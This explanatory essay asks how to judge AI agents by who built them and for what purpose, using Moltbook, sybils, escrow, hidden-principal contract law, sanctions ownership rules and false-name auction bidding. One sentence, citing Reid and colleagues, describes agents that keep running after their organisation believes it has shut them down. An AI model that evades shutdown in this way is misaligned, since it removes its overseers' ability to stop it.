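# Deciding whether to deal with an AI agent: who made it, and for what purpose

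## Why it is hard to know who is behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal in steps and acts without a person approving each step. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Companies use them to answer customers and write software, and some agents now shop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that certain Australian bank customers have been able to authorise an agent to complete purchases on their cards since January 2026. Anyone who deals with such an agent, directly or through an agent of their own, may not know the origin of their *counterparty* (the other side of the deal). Deciding how much that origin should matter involves economics and company law as well as computer science.

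Moltbook is the best-documented case of how hard it is to know who is behind an AI agent. It is a Reddit-like forum whose members are meant to be AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, and within days the site reported about 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security firm Wiz then discovered that they could read the site's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it had no way to check that an "agent" was AI. According to The Daily Wire, Gal Nagli of Wiz had registered about 500,000 of the accounts. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) puts the number at a million and says Nagli had an AI agent register them.

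The average of 88 agents for each of 17,000 people is misleading, partly because it includes 500,000 accounts from Nagli's test. Without them, the average is about 59. If the test actually created a million of the 1.6 million accounts that Huamani reports, the average is about 35. The count of 17,000 is also uncertain. It may leave out some people who ran agents, because linking an agent to a human operator was optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). It may count others twice, because an owner record held little more than an email address and an X handle. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that 31% of 18,651 owner accounts on X had no followers, which suggests that many were opened just for Moltbook. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted only 184,909 agents that posted or commented at least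 once in the first eight months, about 12% of the 1.5 million registered.

So the ratio is a poor estimate of how many agents a typical person ran. But the episode does show that one person could appear on the site as half a million members, at almost no cost, and that other members could not tell. Wiz could compare the number of agents with the number of owners only because the database was exposed.

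Some operators appear to have run many agents at once. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the 405,707 comments collected, and posted nearly all of theirs on a single day. Where two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers from this timing that one person ran all four, and it is hard to think of another explanation. Agents' names are a cruder clue to who runs them. Of the first 22,020 agents observed, 31% belonged to batches that shared a base name, such as the 167 agents called "coalition_node".

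Moltbook was a curiosity with little money at stake, and its weekly active population later fell by more than 90%, but interest in networks of agents has continued. Meta agreed to buy the site in March 2026 (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). According to eWeek's *Meta Just Purchased Moltbook, a Social Network Run by Bots*, Meta valued it as a way for agents to verify their identities and stay tied to human owners, which is odd given what Wiz had found. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in October Mark Zuckerberg described a plan for billions of Meta's Muse agents to work together in one network, but it gives few details of how this would work.

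### What an agent costs

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus surrounding software that runs a loop of planning the next step, acting and observing the result. The software also gives the model its tools, such as a web browser or a payment account. Agents often differ only in their configuration. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how the person who set up an agent on Moltbook wrote a few text files setting its beliefs, personality and posting rules.

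The owner of such an agent can copy it by duplicating its files and starting the program again. The copy has its own memory of what it has done since, and behaves as a separate agent. The owner can rename it by editing a line of text and delete it by stopping the program. Running the agent costs money because computing power is scarce, even when the agent's skills are free to copy. But an idle identity with a name and a profile needs hardly any computing power.

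A firm has to register with a state before it can sue and be sued in that state's courts, which makes others willing to sign contracts with it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents have no equivalent, though there are proposals to create one. A human employee has one body, a legal name and a work history, and can't easily shed any of them after being fired or sued. Reid and colleagues observe that neither dismissal nor liability deters an agent whose identity lasts only as long as its task.

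The cost of creating extra names affects whether people do it. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) analyses online communities whose members pay each other for favours in a private currency. A member who appears under several names gets picked for paid work more often. If extra names cost nothing, the best strategy is to create as many as possible, whatever everyone else does. Even a modest cost per name is often enough to stop this.

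Because copying an agent is cheap, it is also unclear how many parties there are. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulates an exact copy of one agent's planning skill under three sets of market rules. Under ordinary rules, the copy is a new supplier, which owes the work and gets paid for it. In the second market, the original owner licenses the skill to a temporary helper, which has no account and disappears when the task is done. In the third, the copy is a successor that inherits the original's promises but not its money, and the family of copies shares one duty to deliver. The software does the same thing in all three simulations. A customer can't tell from the code whom to hold to a promise, because that depends on the rules of the market.

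### Agents that launch agents

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Its *maker* is whoever created, configured and launched it. Often one person is both, or the principal is a company and the maker is its software supplier. But agents can also launch other agents, whose maker is then a program. The developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. If each of those could launch 100 more, a single request would put 10,000 agents to work three steps away from the person who made the request.

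*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an invented example set in 2030. A man taps "yes" when his phone offers to speed up his internet connection. His AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which use a second company's analysis service and a cluster of small, cheap agents from a third. The small agents consult an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. One agent in the chain had approved the routing, under a name and build number that nobody now recognises. The small agents no longer exist, and every company says its software followed instructions.

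The trail in that story breaks even if nobody lies, because each agent can identify at most its caller, and some of the agents no longer exist by the time anyone asks. Current technical standards work well for one step of delegation, in which a person authorises an agent. For longer chains, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no standard in use that lets an outsider verify each step back to the start. Records are often poor even inside companies. The same paper cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run their agents on shared access keys, which means a log entry may not identify the agent that acted. Even with a complete technical trail, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues, the common protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent, though they can establish that somebody authorised it to use a system.

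An agent may also have no one directing it. Reid and colleagues describe agents that keep running after an organisation believes it has shut them down, using resources and taking actions that outsiders will still attribute to that organisation.

### The five parts of provenance

The question "Who made this agent?" therefore has several answers. An agent's *provenance* is the set of facts about its origin, which has five parts. The right-hand column of the table gives these facts for an imaginary agent that sells used camera lenses.

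| Part | What it covers | The lens seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Who trained the language model | A large AI laboratory |
| Builder and operator | Who configured the agent and who runs it | A start-up that rents out sales agents |
| Principal | Whom the agent acts for | A second-hand camera dealer |
| Parent agent | Which agent launched it, if any | The dealer's stock-control agent |
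| Purpose | What job its maker gave it | Sell 30 lenses by Friday for at least $400 each |

The laboratory has never heard of the dealer. The start-up rents the same sales agent to hundreds of shops, some better run than others. The dealer hasn't seen this agent, because the stock-control agent launched it overnight. If the dealer were going out of business and wanted deposits on lenses it doesn't have, only the last row would change. A buyer who had checked the other four rows would learn nothing about the change.

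Conversely, the start-up could replace the language model while the agent keeps its name, principal and customer reviews. Otsuka and colleagues warn against treating the model, the configured agent, the running program and the authority behind it as one thing, because checking one does not verify the others. For instance, a model's published documentation does not prove that the agent is running that model.

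### Proxies, shell companies and sybils

All of this can go wrong with nobody hiding anything. Some parties do hide, and they have a few distinct ways of doing it.

A *proxy* is an agent or person that deals in its own name for someone whose identity is hidden. The other party knows who the proxy is, and the proxy may have an excellent record, but the other party doesn't know whose wishes it is carrying out. Bidders at art auctions have long used proxies, and a wish for privacy is weak evidence of bad intent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agent identity in China, argues that individuals and small businesses have good reason not to reveal their legal identities to every platform and trading partner their agents meet.

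A *shell company* has few or no assets or operations of its own, and its owner uses it to hold property or to limit their own liability. The name on the contract may be accurate, and a buyer may even know who the owner is, but the company that owes the money may have nothing to pay with.

*Sybils* are identities that look independent but are controlled by one party, which hides how many separate parties there are. If a firm presents its 200 agents as unconnected traders, they are sybils, even if each runs on a different model. If the firm runs them openly under its own name, they are not sybils, however alike they are. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, adds that an operator who can cheaply start a fleet of agents can just as easily deny owning it.

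These disguises combine. One person can own a shell company that runs forty sybils and does its selling through a proxy.

*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and coming back under a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the choice facing an agent that holds a customer's money. If the agent cheats, it keeps the money but loses its reputation and has to pay to build a new identity. The less a new identity costs, the less the agent has to lose by cheating, provided that nobody can link the old name to the new one or to the person who controls both.

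Someone else can also take over an agent that has earned a good reputation. The Moltbook database contained the access key of every registered agent, including the most popular ones, and anyone who copied a key could post as that agent.

### A $1,000 prepayment

Suppose a buyer's agent has found what its principal wants at a good price. The seller's agent asks for $1,000 now and promises delivery later. The two agents have never dealt with each other, and the buyer's principal has never heard of the seller. The seller's agent shows 40 good ratings but offers no other information about where it came from.

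The ratings could come from 40 satisfied customers, or the seller could have written them through sybils. If the buyer pays a cheat, it loses $1,000. If it turns away an honest seller, both sides lose a trade that would have left them better off, so refusing every stranger has a price as well. Before it pays, the buyer has to settle the following:

- Does it matter for this deal who made the seller's agent, or would some protection make the answer irrelevant?
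- Are the seller and its 40 raters really separate parties?
- If the goods never arrive, who answers for it? Can the seller's agent show a *credential*, meaning a digitally signed statement about the agent that the buyer can check?
- If a company owns the agent, what does the company itself own, and who is its *beneficial owner*, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it? Would a court make that owner pay the company's debts, a step that lawyers call *veil piercing*?
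- What did its maker build the agent to do? Someone may have chosen a representative with harsher goals or tighter limits than their own in order to get a better bargain, which economists call *strategic delegation*.
- If some of these answers never come, on what terms is the deal still worth making? The buyer could pay in instalments, for example, or ask the seller's agent for a *stake*, a deposit that it forfeits if it turns out to have cheated.

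## Deciding whether the maker matters for this deal

Someone who tries a used lens on a camera at a flea market and pays cash for it has little reason to ask whom the seller works for. But a buyer who sends the same seller $1,000 and waits for a parcel has good reason to ask, because the result depends on what the seller does after being paid.

Traders can often rearrange a deal to close that gap. This usually costs less than investigating the other side, and it protects against a cheat with forty false names as well as a careless stranger. But some people also object to who ends up with their money or goods, and rearranging the deal doesn't resolve that objection.

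### Swaps, escrow and clearing houses

The simplest protection is for both sides to hand over what they owe at the same moment. Two agents can do this with digital assets through a *smart contract*, a blockchain program that makes a transfer when its conditions hold. The program moves both assets or neither. *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) describes such programs as extremely reliable at rules of the form "if X then Y" and useless for anything that calls for interpretation. A smart contract can swap two tokens that it controls, but it can't check what is inside a parcel.

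Even when goods and payment change hands at the same time, the seller may not own the goods. Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, describes a New York case in which an art dealer bought a painting from a man named Wertz, who had no right to sell it. Wertz had given the dealer telephone numbers, and one call would have revealed that he worked at a delicatessen. The dealer argued that nobody in the art trade asks such questions. The court thought this made the dealer's conduct worse and ruled against the dealer. In another case, a woman bought a diamond ring from an auction company that had no permission to sell it. She kept the ring because she was an ordinary customer with no grounds for suspicion. So even a buyer who pays on the spot should ask about the seller if something looks wrong.

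*Escrow* is for deals in which payment and delivery can't happen at the same time. The buyer pays a third party, and the seller ships the goods after confirming that the money is there. The third party pays the seller once the buyer has inspected the goods, or refunds the buyer if nothing arrives. The buyer no longer has to trust the seller not to vanish, but both sides have to trust the escrow service, which could be the seller under another name. Fake escrow websites are an old fraud, so the buyer should choose a service that it knew before the deal began.

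Escrow also needs someone to settle disputes. A buyer can falsely claim that the box was empty, and a seller can send a lens with a fault that appears a month after the payment is released. Fisher and McCormack argue that the companies building payment systems for AI agents have neglected disputes. Both have an interest in this, since Fisher runs a company that sells systems for recording agreements and McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association. But they are right that paying for something and getting what was promised are different problems.

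A *clearing house* stands between the two sides for the whole life of a contract. After two of its members agree on a trade, it replaces their contract with two new ones, one in which it buys from the seller and one in which it sells to the buyer. Suppose one agent agrees to sell another 1,000 hours of computing time next month at $2 an hour, but the buyer disappears and the market price falls to $1.50. The clearing house still pays the seller $2,000, so the seller never needs to learn who the buyer was. It then resells the hours for $1,500 and covers the $500 loss, first from the buyer's *margin*, which is collateral the buyer had to deposit and top up as prices moved, and then from a fund to which all members contribute.

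The clearing house does need to know, so it checks members' finances before admitting them. In effect it investigates each trader once, which saves every other trader the trouble. This works for standard goods that trade in volume, but not for a second-hand lens, because the clearing house has to be able to price the goods every day and replace a broken contract quickly. The arrangement also makes the whole market depend on one institution. In October 1987 the fund that guaranteed trades on Hong Kong's futures exchange couldn't cover its losses, and the government and a group of banks had to rescue it.

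Ordinary payment systems offer a weaker form of the same protection. Fisher and McCormack point out that a card payment goes through banks that have checked who their customers are, whereas a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet may not be traceable to anyone. Even for the same item, an agent's chances of getting its money back depend heavily on which method it uses.

### Deals that still depend on origin

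Anyone who gives credit relies on a promise, and a buyer who prepays gives the seller credit. In Rasmusen's numerical example, a seller who doesn't know who stands behind a buyer loses a sale that would have suited everyone. The buyer has no assets and orders goods on credit. The goods cost the seller $90 to make, and the buyer can resell them for $105 unless there is a recession, which has a 10% chance of happening. In a recession, the goods are worth nothing and the buyer won't pay. The seller therefore asks for $101, which brings in $90.90 on average.

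Now suppose the buyer is secretly acting for a rich company that must honour the contract whatever happens. The company would pay $101 every time for goods that bring in $94.50 on average, so it turns down the deal. If the seller had known about the company, any price between $90 and $94.50 would have left both better off. A principal with good credit thus has a reason to identify itself, because otherwise its agent has to pay the price sellers charge unknown buyers.

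Some purchases are hard to judge even after delivery. A buyer of a security audit may not discover for a year that the auditor's agent skipped half the tests, and by then an escrow service would have released the money, so the buyer has to judge the work by who did it. Who provides the agent also matters in a long relationship. A shop that has an agent manage its stock for three years can't write a contract term for every situation that might come up, and the operator could replace the agent's model or go out of business.

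Votes and ratings may involve no goods or money to put in escrow, and their value depends on how many separate parties gave them. The maker also matters when an agent makes a threat, since how seriously to take it depends partly on what the maker built the agent to do.

Some reasons for wanting to know a counterparty's identity are better than others. Rasmusen compares a seller who unknowingly sells to a bitter enemy with one who unknowingly sells to a rich buyer. The first seller is worse off than if the sale had never happened, because they hate the enemy having the goods. The second is glad to have sold at the agreed price but wishes they had asked for more. Rasmusen sees a case for cancelling only the first sale. Buyers often hide their identity to avoid being charged more. For example, a developer who is buying twenty plots for a shopping centre doesn't want the owner of the last plot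 to find out and demand a much higher price.

### Hidden principals in contract law

In England and the United States, a contract made by an agent normally binds a principal whom the other side has never heard of, and the principal can enforce it. This is odd, because contracts are meant to rest on consent and the other side never consented to deal with the principal. Rasmusen defends the rule on the grounds that the principal chose the agent and can control it more easily than anyone else can. The other side also gains, because it can sue the agent or the principal.

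In the best-known American case, the Kelly company wanted paving blocks from a competitor, Barber. Kelly's president suspected that Barber might refuse to quote a price, so Kelly gave a man named Booth the money and had him order the blocks in his own name. The blocks were defective. When Kelly sued, Barber replied that it would never have sold to Kelly. Cardozo, in *Kelly Asphalt Block Co. v. Barber Asphalt Paving Co.* (1914), ruled for Kelly. Barber had contracted with Booth, as it intended, and Booth was personally liable on the contract. Barber had not asked Booth about Kelly, and Booth had not lied. Cardozo left open what would happen if an agent falsely denied having a principal.

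The Restatement of Agency is a summary of American common law that doesn't bind judges but often guides them. Under section 6.11 of its third edition, the other side can cancel the contract if the agent falsely said it wasn't acting for anyone and the agent or the principal had notice that the other side would have refused to deal with the principal. The second edition had much the same rule.

*Hirsch v. Silberstein* (Cohen, 1967) shows that the second condition can be hard to meet. A Pennsylvania couple sold the plot beside their home for $10,000 to the Silbersteins, who had told the sellers' estate agent that they planned to live there. On the day of the sale, the Silbersteins transferred the plot to the Crosses, a Black couple for whom they had been acting all along. The sellers sued to recover the plot. They insisted they had no prejudice against Black people, and the court found no evidence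 that they would have refused to sell to the Crosses. The sellers had also received their full asking price, so they had lost nothing that a court could compensate.

English judges make an exception for contracts in which the other person's identity is central. legalguide.ie's *Principal & Third Party* summarises the main cases. In *Said v. Butt* (1920), a theatre had twice refused to sell a ticket to Said, who was in a dispute with its managing director. Said got a friend to buy one, and the theatre turned Said away at the door. The judge held that Said had no contract because the personal element was so strong. In *Dyster v. Randall* (1926), Dyster knew that Randall would never sell him a piece of land, so he bought it through an agent. The court enforced the sale because the buyer's identity mattered little in a sale of land.

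It's hard for a trader to tell in advance which of these two cases a new deal will follow. An American seller may have a better chance if it has already refused the principal. Rasmusen cites a treatise for the rule that most US courts don't let a principal use a secret agent to evade an actual refusal. Kelly, by contrast, had only guessed that Barber would refuse.

A party who cares about the other side's identity must ask about it, say which answers would end the deal, and put this in the contract in careful wording. The contract in *Hirsch* forbade the buyers to assign the agreement without permission, but the court held that buying the land and then transferring it was not an assignment. A clause against acting for or reselling to a named person would have been harder to avoid. Rasmusen adds that a seller reveals only its dislikes by proposing such a clause. An AI agent could ask these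 questions in every negotiation with almost no effort, and keep a record of the answers.

### Ownership rules in sanctions and export law

US sanctions law works in nearly the opposite way. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps lists of *blocked persons*, with whom Americans generally may not deal. The ban also covers any company that is at least 50% owned by blocked persons, even if the company isn't on a list. A business can't escape the ban by not asking whom it is dealing with during the negotiation, because OFAC can impose civil fines even if the business didn't know.

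Indirect ownership is counted one company at a time. If blocked persons directly hold a combined 50% or more of a company, that company is treated as blocked too, and everything it owns counts as owned by a blocked person. The same test then applies to the next company down the chain. Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* gives the first example in the table below. The second and third come from *New 50 Percent Rule*, and the fourth from ACSS, an association of sanctions specialists. X and Y are blocked persons, and the last column shows the product of the percentages along each chain, which is how an investor would work out their real share.

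| Who owns what | Share that counts | Result | Real share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X owns 50% of A, which owns 50% of B | 50% of B | B is off limits | 25% |
| X owns 10% of B and 50% of A, which owns 40% of B | 10% + 40% = 50% of B | B is off limits | 30% |
| X and Y each own 25% of A | 25% + 25% = 50% of A | A is off limits | 50% |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, which each own 50% of C | None of C | C is allowed | 25% |

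X has the same real share of the company at the bottom in the first and last rows, but the results are opposite. The 50% test is a rough measure of control. It is easy to apply if the ownership records are accurate, but also easy to get around, for instance by selling a few shares to a cousin. OFAC issued guidance on sham transactions in March 2026. Alpert and Zhang write in *The 50% Rule Is Dead, Long Live the 50% Rule* that this guidance makes the 50% figure "a floor, not a ceiling" for a company's checks, which should also look at the economic reality behind the paperwork.

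The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a similar test for exports in September 2025. Its "Affiliates Rule" extended restrictions on certain listed foreign firms to any foreign company at least 50% owned by those firms (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension until January 10, 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force, but it may return in about five weeks.

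A newer export rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, uses a different test of origin. It covers advanced chips in data centres that rent out computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule requires a licence if the data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) describes the purpose as stopping customers from getting round limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely. An AI agent that rents computing time could be such a customer. The data centre would then need to know where the agent's principal and the principal's ultimate parent have their headquarters.

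Contract law and sanctions law can differ this much because they address different harms. The seller of paving blocks was protecting its own interests and could have asked a question or added a clause. Sanctions are meant to keep money and goods from the people on the list, so they apply even when both sides are content with the deal, and escrow would only help the forbidden payment go through.

### Applying the rules to AI agents

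Sanctions and export rules are easier to apply because they bind people and companies, and a company has the same owners whether a person or a program negotiates for it. In practice, though, nobody can check an agent's principal against a sanctions or export-control list if the agent won't name that principal.

Nearly all American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no human reviews it. This leaves open whether the rules on hidden principals apply. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as a "person" who consents to act for someone else, which on a plain reading excludes software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) still uses agency law as a framework for AI agents, and cites more than thirty years of scholarship on the legal status of artificial agents, including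 whether they can make binding contracts.

A court might treat the software as a tool and its user as the party to the contract, but several questions would remain unsettled. One is whether a shopping agent's invented statement "I act for no one" counts as a false denial by its user. Another is whether a user can rely on a secret spending limit in an AI agent's settings. An undisclosed human principal can't rely on secret instructions that gave the agent less authority than it appeared to have. Fisher and McCormack also ask whether the relevant company is the one that built the agent, the one that deployed it, or the user who configured it.

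A more basic problem is that an AI agent has no legal personality and owns nothing, so if it hides its principal, the other side has nobody to sue unless it can trace whoever is behind the agent. In *Kelly Asphalt*, by contrast, Cardozo could uphold the contract because Booth, the agent, was a real party to it, with a reputation and money of his own. Rasmusen gives this as the reason why the agent of a hidden principal stays liable, since the other side relied on that agent's own qualities when it agreed to deal.

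### Conduct or origin

There is a case for judging an agent only by its conduct. If it delivers good lenses on time, it seems unfair to hold its maker against it. Barber wanted payment for its blocks and got it. Asking who made an agent can also let people act on prejudice, and the Crosses may have had good reason to buy through someone else. The questions may also fail to catch cheats, who will lie about who made their agents, while an honest operator with an unpopular name tells the truth and loses the sale.

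This argument works well where a buyer can see the agent's conduct before risking much. In a first deal with a prepayment, the buyer has to pay before seeing any. The agent may have a record with others, but the record could be false, or the operator could have changed the agent's instructions since then. An agent that behaved well in fifty $10 sales may have been building trust so it could cheat in a $5,000 one. The buyer therefore has to predict how the agent will behave, and facts about its origin are some of the best evidence the buyer has.

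A maker's record may be better evidence about an AI agent than a firm's record is about one of its employees. Employees of the same firm can differ greatly in honesty, but copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and tools tend to behave alike, so a complaint about one is a reason to be wary of the others. The maker's record shows how all of its agents have behaved. This supports asking who configured and runs an agent, and what happened to earlier customers. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an agent because of the country its model comes from, unless the law requires that or there is evidence that the model behaves differently.

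Judging an agent only by its conduct is most defensible when the terms of the deal allow that conduct to be observed before payment. When they don't, the agent's origin has to serve as evidence instead. If the objection is to who benefits from the deal, as with an enemy or a blocked person, good conduct does not remove it.

### Paying the $1,000

Suppose the goods are worth $1,200 to the buyer whose agent is deciding whether to prepay. The buyer gains $200 if the seller delivers and loses $1,000 if not. Paying in advance makes sense only if the chance of delivery is above 83%, because 0.83 × $1,200 is about $1,000.

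Suppose 95% of sellers who name a traceable company deliver, but only 75% of those who name nobody do. Origin then decides whether the buyer should go ahead. It should pay a seller from the first group, for an average gain of $140, and refuse one from the second, where it would lose $100 on average. But for every 25 cheats the buyer avoids by refusing, it also turns away 75 sellers who would have delivered.

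If the buyer uses an escrow service that charges it $30 whatever happens, it loses $30 instead of $1,000 when nothing arrives. The deal is then worth making whenever the chance of delivery is above 15%, and both groups are far above that. The buyer still learns as much from the seller's origin, but the information no longer changes what it should do about the risk of non-delivery.

The buyer's agent should therefore propose escrow before it starts an investigation. An honest seller might decline because it needs the cash to buy stock, so a refusal is not proof of fraud, but the buyer then needs to be 83% sure again. A deposit from the seller or a smaller first payment could also reduce the risk. Even if the seller accepts escrow, the buyer has to consider whether it can judge the goods within the inspection period, and an American buyer has to avoid sellers on OFAC's lists.

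If the seller insists on payment in advance, the agent should ask whom the seller is acting for and state that the buyer won't deal with a principal who stays hidden. A false answer may later allow the buyer to cancel the contract, although no settled rule covers one given by an AI. A right to cancel is of little use against a seller that nobody can find. If the buyer has no name to check and only the 40 ratings to go on, it would need to be confident that those ratings came from real customers before sending the money.

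## Checking whether many agents are one party

Buyers sometimes need to know how many separate parties are involved for reasons other than ratings. A buyer who collects quotes from five agents learns little about the market price if one firm runs all five. A company that keeps copies of its files with three storage providers is no safer than with one if all three are the same business.

Sybils also let one party take more than its share of anything free and divided equally. Suppose a computing provider gives away 1,000 spare hours, split evenly among everyone who applies. With 100 applicants, each gets 10 hours. If one of them also applies under 25 false names, each name gets 8 hours, and that applicant collects 208. The other 99 lose two hours each, which is too little to be worth investigating.

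Votes are even easier to distort, and a clever voting rule can't make up for not knowing how many voters there are. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, explain how poorly elections must work if anyone can vote repeatedly under false names. Majority rule fails because the losing side can always add names. With two options, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to vote twice is to choose an option if every vote is for it and otherwise toss a coin. A single opponent can then reduce the chance of winning to 50% for an option with 100 supporters. With three or more options, the best such rule is to pick two at random, regardless of the votes, and apply the same procedure to those two.

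### Splitting a bid between two names

A bidder in an auction can gain from using a second name when several items are for sale at once and someone wants them as a set, even though extra bids normally push the price up.

The standard method in economic theory for such a sale is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule. Each bidder states what each combination of items is worth to it, and the seller accepts the bids with the highest total value. Each winner then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

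payment = (the most the other bidders could have got without this bidder) − (what they get with it)

A bidder with one identity can't do better than to bid honestly, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays for a given set of items.

Suppose a rival offers $100 for items A and B together and nothing for either alone. An attacker values the pair at $80 and also has no use for a single item. If the attacker bids honestly, the rival wins and pays $80. Instead, the attacker enters as two bidders, one offering $100 for A and the other $100 for B. Their bids total $200, so they win. Without the bidder for A, the others could have got at most $100, either from the rival taking both items or from the bidder for B taking B. With the bidder for A present, the others still get $100, because the bidder for B has B. The difference is zero, so the bidder for A pays nothing. By the same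 calculation, the bidder for B also pays nothing.

| How the attacker enters | Winner | Seller receives | Attacker's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bidder, $80 for the pair | Rival | $80 | $0 |
| One bidder, $101 for the pair | Attacker | $100 | −$20 |
| Two bidders, $80 for one item each | Attacker | $40 | $40 |
| Two bidders, $100 for one item each | Attacker | $0 | $80 |

Each false bid makes the other appear to displace nobody. The seller loses $80, and the items go to the party that values them less. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a version with two bids of $80, in which each false bidder pays $20.

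Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara analysed this fraud in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2002; published in a journal in 2004). In their example, the cheat would have won anyway and uses a second name only to save money. It values each of two items at 7, and a rival offers 12 for the pair. The cheat pays 12 under one name, but 5 for each item, or 10 in total, under two.

The attacker loses $10 overall if a third bidder offers $90 for A alone, because the false bidder for A then has to pay $90. But an attacker can sometimes abandon a name that wins something it doesn't want. In another of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, a rival offers $100 for the pair, someone else offers $40 for A, and the attacker wants only B, which it values at $20. It bids $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another. Both bids win, and the attacker owes $40 under the first name and nothing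 under the second, so it abandons the first and keeps B for free. A deposit of more than $20 from each bidder would make this unprofitable.

Few real sales use the VCG rule in full, but Yokoo and colleagues proved that any auction has the same problem if it must always give the items to those who value them most. To illustrate their argument, suppose a large buyer offers $12 for A and B together, while one small buyer values A at $10 and another values B at $10. The small buyers should win. Either would still win with a bid just above $2, so the auction can't charge either of them much more than $2. Now suppose that, instead of the two small buyers, there is one buyer who values each item at $10. This buyer could pose as the two small ones, so the auction can't charge it much more than $4 for the pair. If this buyer instead values each item at only $5, the large buyer should win, because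 $12 is more than $10. But the other buyer can claim to value each item at $10 and get both for about $4, so it has good reason to lie.

The proof depends on the large buyer wanting the items as a set. Yokoo and colleagues also showed that the VCG rule is safe for identical items if each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves more broadly that bidders gain nothing by using false names if extra items add less and less to the combined value of all the other bidders. It is not enough for this to hold for each bidder separately. An auction of interchangeable computing hours may therefore be safe unless somebody needs 100 chips at once for a job and 99 would be useless.

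The seller could also sell A and B only as a single lot. Bidding under extra names can then only raise the price. But the lot may go to a bidder who wants just one of the items, and the other is wasted.

### Telling strangers apart without an authority

All of these tricks would fail if the market could count parties instead of names. Douceur (2002) concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that a computer on a network where it knows strangers only by their messages needs a trusted authority to confirm that different identities belong to different parties. Without one, the only direct evidence that two identities are separate is that together they do something one party could not do alone.

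For example, the buyer could ask each of the 40 raters to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop one minute. Someone with as much computing power as 40 laptops can pass as all 40. If the buyer sends the puzzles one after another, a single laptop can pass as any number of raters.

Relying on introductions is no better. If the buyer accepts anyone for whom three accepted members vouch, three dishonest members can bring in as many false names as they like. Honest members can also be fooled if they test newcomers at different times. With 300 honest testers, one laptop can pass as 100 parties, each checked by a different group of three testers.

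Douceur concluded that such tests work only under strict conditions. All parties must have nearly equal resources, and everyone must test every identity at the same time. The number of parties required to vouch for an identity must also exceed the number of cheats in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network of computers. They seem even less realistic for AI agents, since one operator may have a laptop and another a rented data centre.

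The authority need not be an official body. Some systems rely on internet addresses, which a central organisation hands out. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that many people can share one address, so any limit on accounts per address has to be high. An authority helps only if it checks that nobody enrols twice. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this usually has to be done manually or in person, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

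Who could check whether many AI agents are one party depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents run by one organisation, agents that several organisations deploy under agreed rules, and agents that meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A company can keep a list of its own agents, and a marketplace can require its members to identify themselves. On public infrastructure, nobody is responsible for identifying agents, so traders there tend to rely on reputation instead.

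### Reputation and market size

Reputation rules differ in how easily sybils can exploit them. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no *symmetric* rule is safe from them. A symmetric rule, such as an average star rating, depends only on the pattern of who rated whom, not on anyone's name.

An attacker could copy the entire market, creating a sybil for every real trader and a false rating for every real rating. One sybil would then hold the same position in the copy as the best-rated seller holds in the real market, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score.

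Cheng and Friedman found that asymmetric rules can work if they measure trust from one trader's point of view. One such rule calculates the *maximum flow* of trust from a buyer to a seller. Suppose the buyer has bought $500 of goods from a printing firm without trouble, and the printing firm has bought $200 of goods from the seller. At most $200 of trust can flow to the seller along this path. If 40 sybils each report buying $10,000 of goods from the seller, the maximum stays at $200, because no trust flows from the buyer to the sybils.

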